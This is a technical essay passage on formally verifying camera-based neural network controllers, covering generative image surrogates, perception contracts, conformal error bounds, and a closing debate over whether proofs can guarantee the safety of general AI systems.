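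Some scenes are simple enough to describe exactly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) builds an image from separate objects, such as a cart and a pole. It bounds each pixel by linear functions as the objects move, then blends the objects into a full image. The resulting reachable sets provably contain the true ones. The experiments used standard control tasks whose images a program draws from a few shapes, but a real scene such as a road at dusk can't be broken down this way.

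### A generated picture in place of the camera

The usual substitute is a second neural network that learns to imitate the camera. Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced the idea in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022). They trained a generator on pairs of states and images to produce an image from the state and a few extra numbers, called latents, that account for the differences between images taken in the same state. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that maps the state and latents to an action, and existing verifiers can process this network.

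The example was an aircraft that has to stay on a runway while taxiing at 5 m/s. A camera on the wing takes pictures, which software reduces to 8 by 16 gray pixels. A perception network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. To make verification feasible, the team then trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN.

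Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) added a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. They treated several control cycles as one long network so that errors accumulated less. For grayscale images, they divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 safe, found collisions from 3,463 and could not decide the remaining 3,868.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to the GAN's latents, which are random noise. The latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of values corresponds to the conditions on a real road. If the range is wide, the verifier has to check many images that the camera would never take. Geng and colleagues therefore removed the latents, so that their generator produces exactly one image for each state.

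They also trained the generator to produce images that lead the controller to the right action, even if the background is wrong, because the controller affects the car only through its actions. During training, they covered small patches of each real image to find which pixels influence the controller most, and penalized errors in those pixels more heavily. A second penalty applied to differences between the controller's action on the generated image and its action on the real one.

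The table compares the deterministic generator with a GAN. The action error is the average difference between the action on a generated image and the action on a real one. The path deviation is the difference between runs with generated images and runs with real images, as a percentage of each state variable's range. The last column gives the average width of the computed interval for the safety margin over 20 steps. Narrower intervals show whether the system is safe in more cases.

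| System | Generator | Action error | Path deviation | Width of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | GAN | 0.064 | 5.49% | 0.963 |
| Cart-pole | deterministic | 0.014 | 0.80% | 0.014 |
| Car on a hill | GAN | 0.311 | 3.52% | 0.322 |
| Car on a hill | deterministic | 0.018 | 0.07% | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | GAN | 0.020 | 0.13% | 1.533 |
| Pendulum | deterministic | 0.013 | 0.08% | 0.793 |
| Braking car | GAN | 0.123 | 5.26% | 1.832 |
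| Braking car | deterministic | 0.025 | 4.45% | 0.477 |

The penalty on actions mattered most for the car on a hill. Without it, the generator's images were slightly closer to the real ones, but the action error was 0.248 and the path deviation 3.05%, almost as bad as with the GAN. Pixel accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a surrogate is good enough. The penalty can also be too strong. With a very large weight on it, the actions stayed accurate, but the images became up to 10.8 times less accurate than without it. Geng and colleagues write that the generator then fits the controller instead of the camera. Such a generator may be useless for a different controller, so the surrogate would need to be checked again whenever the controller is retrained.

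For the braking car, the most realistic of the four scenes, removing the latents made the intervals much narrower but barely improved the path deviation. An average deviation of 4.45% also does not bound the worst case. Extending a proof from the surrogate to the real camera would require a bound $\epsilon$ on the difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images. The analysis could then treat that difference as a disturbance, as Abate and colleagues did when they replaced a plant with a network. They could prove their $\epsilon$ because they had the plant's equations. For a camera, there are no equations to check the generator against, so it can only be checked against more images.

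### Latents with a physical meaning

A generator with one image per state also leaves out the variation that makes cameras hard to model. A proof that covers only the image taken at noon may not hold at dusk. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) raise this objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They restore the latents but make each one a physical quantity with a stated range, such as one describing the light, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers.

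In their generator, the state determines the image's geometry. The latents enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels of the image, which changes its appearance but leaves the objects in place. This makes the generator small and easy to bound. Verifiers already handle most of its operations, and the product of a latent and an image feature needs only the McCormick relaxation described earlier for barrier certificates. The color version has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN it replaces. On images left out of training, it scores 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, while the GAN scores 0.489.

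The controller sets the car's braking 20 times per second. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. Akinwande and colleagues first simulate many starting states and latents in each cell to look for collisions. For cells where they find none, they compute reachable states forward, split the cells that fail, and then work backward from the collision to show that the states reached so far can't lead to it. The table gives their results next to those of Cai, Fan and Bak.

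| Images and generator | Analysis | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Gray, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color, physical latents | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows use the same generator, so the progress there comes from the analysis. The backward step alone proved 3,774 cells. The color problem had no published results before, and the program hadn't yet reached 1,822 of the problem's 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. A collision in a cell doesn't always mean the network failed, because a car that starts too fast and too close can't stop whatever its camera shows.

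The analysis is stricter than reality because it lets the latents change freely from one cycle to the next, although the light on a real road rarely flickers 20 times per second. But it addresses an easier problem than the published color benchmark, which estimates distance with an attention network, the type of network behind most current AI systems. Akinwande and colleagues replaced that network with a convolutional one. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with the full-size attention network. However, the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that estimates distance more accurately and one that is practical to verify.

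The scale is still small, with two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. A year earlier, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reported similar limits, requiring grayscale images of fairly low resolution and a generator with few latents. More computing power may raise these limits, but it won't remove the need to assume that the generator matches the camera. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the two. They trained and tested on frames from a driving simulator, so their accuracy measurements apply only to simulated images of a road.

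### Bounding the perception error instead

In many systems, a perception network estimates a few quantities from the image, such as the gap, and a conventional controller acts on those estimates. One can then leave out the image and state how wrong the estimates may be, a condition called a perception contract.

Suppose the contract for the cruise controller allows the camera to overestimate the gap by up to 0.5 m, while the closing speed is exact. At an estimated gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, the true gap may be only 4.5 m. Repeating the earlier calculation with this value gives

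$$b^2 - 600b + 22500 < 0$$

so the car must brake at more than 40.2 m/s² instead of 21.6. As with VerSAILLE, a developer can replace the network without repeating the system proof.

Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues took this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). They started from the safety requirement and looked for simple bounds on the perception output under which the rest of the system was provably safe. They then measured how often the real perception network stayed within those bounds, for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot, and how lighting, road surface and type of plant changed the result. They consider a formal link between the bounds and the real network well beyond available techniques. This contract makes the remaining assumption short and testable, an improvement over a generator with thousands of weights. Testing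 it still requires images, and the contract is false if the network's output falls outside the bounds for even 1% of them.

### Measured error rates and conformal bounds

If the contract is sometimes false, the proof can account for how often. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They replaced the camera and the perception network with a table of error rates measured on a representative set of images. For an aircraft left of the centerline, the table might give "left" in 95% of cases, "center" in 4% and "right" in 1%. A probabilistic model checker then computed the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Because the rates came from a finite sample, they also computed confidence intervals. They added run-time guards that reject images on which the network is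 likely to be wrong.

This analysis assumes that the probability of each reading depends only on the aircraft's position, not on earlier readings. If the network is wrong in 1% of images and it takes three errors in a row to leave the taxiway, the chance that any given three consecutive images are all wrong is one in a million. But if a shadow on the ground causes the error, the shadow will still be there in the next image, and the chance of three errors in a row may be close to 1%.

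Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using whole runs. Record the largest perception error in each of $n$ test runs and sort the results. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the largest error in a new run is no greater than the value in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. The theorem applies to any network and any error distribution, even if errors within a run depend on each other. The verifier then uses the result as a perception contract that holds with 95% probability.

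A single error bound for the whole run can be far too cautious, since a camera usually judges short distances better than long ones. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the bound vary with the system's state and chose it to help verification succeed. In the car-on-a-hill example, this gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods, which varied the bound over time.

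The theorem applies only if the new run comes from the same source as the test runs, and its guarantee is only an average over that source. If 3% of runs take place in fog, a 95% bound can be wrong in every one of them and still hold for 95% of runs overall. The highway simulator had this problem because its front cars rarely braked hard. A bound calibrated on its traffic would have given little assurance about a front car that did.

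### From vehicles to AI in general

Some researchers want to apply the same pattern far beyond vehicles. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a world model that describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. In a dL proof, these correspond to the plant, the safety condition and the tools that check the controller. Clark Barrett and Alessandro Abate, whose verification methods appeared in earlier sections, are coauthors of the paper, and Samuel Teuber has presented VerSAILLE in a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI.

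The case for proofs starts from the limits of testing. The airship controller and the second highway network both had flawless test records, yet verification found dangerous behavior in both. A powerful general-purpose system will encounter situations that no tester thought of, so if its failures could be catastrophic, test results are weak evidence. A proof covers every situation in the model, and the model doesn't have to predict what will happen. For example, the highway proof assumes only limits on speed, acceleration and braking, so it doesn't require a theory of how people drive.

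Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give guarantees about symbols, not about the world. The risks that people fear most from AI, such as help with an engineered pandemic, involve living bodies and societies. He argues that nobody can model these in enough detail for a proof, or measure the starting conditions the proof would need. A looser model doesn't obviously help. Physics supplies true and useful limits for a car, but it is unclear what limits one could place on how a reader will respond to a paragraph of advice. If the model allows every response, no advice is provably safe, just as no driving is provably safe if the model allows any image to appear in any state.

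The work on cameras is the best current test of this disagreement, because cameras are hard to describe with formulas. The results of Akinwande and colleagues support the optimists to the extent that an improved analysis closed a gap of 3,868 cells in about a year, and learned models became smaller and more accurate. But all of that progress was in verifying against the model. The evidence that the model is right still consists of measured errors on sample images, as it did in 2022. Stronger automated provers would speed up verification, which is already improving, but would not supply the missing comparison with a real camera.

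On this evidence, Dickson's objection is convincing for open-ended systems but too broad as a general verdict. An AI system that controls a drug pump or a power plant acts through a few physical quantities, which engineers can bound and monitor at run time, however complicated the AI is. For a system that writes software or advises people, engineers have neither a world model nor a specification. Nobody has written a formula for harmless advice comparable to the car's safety condition, which is that the gap stays positive.
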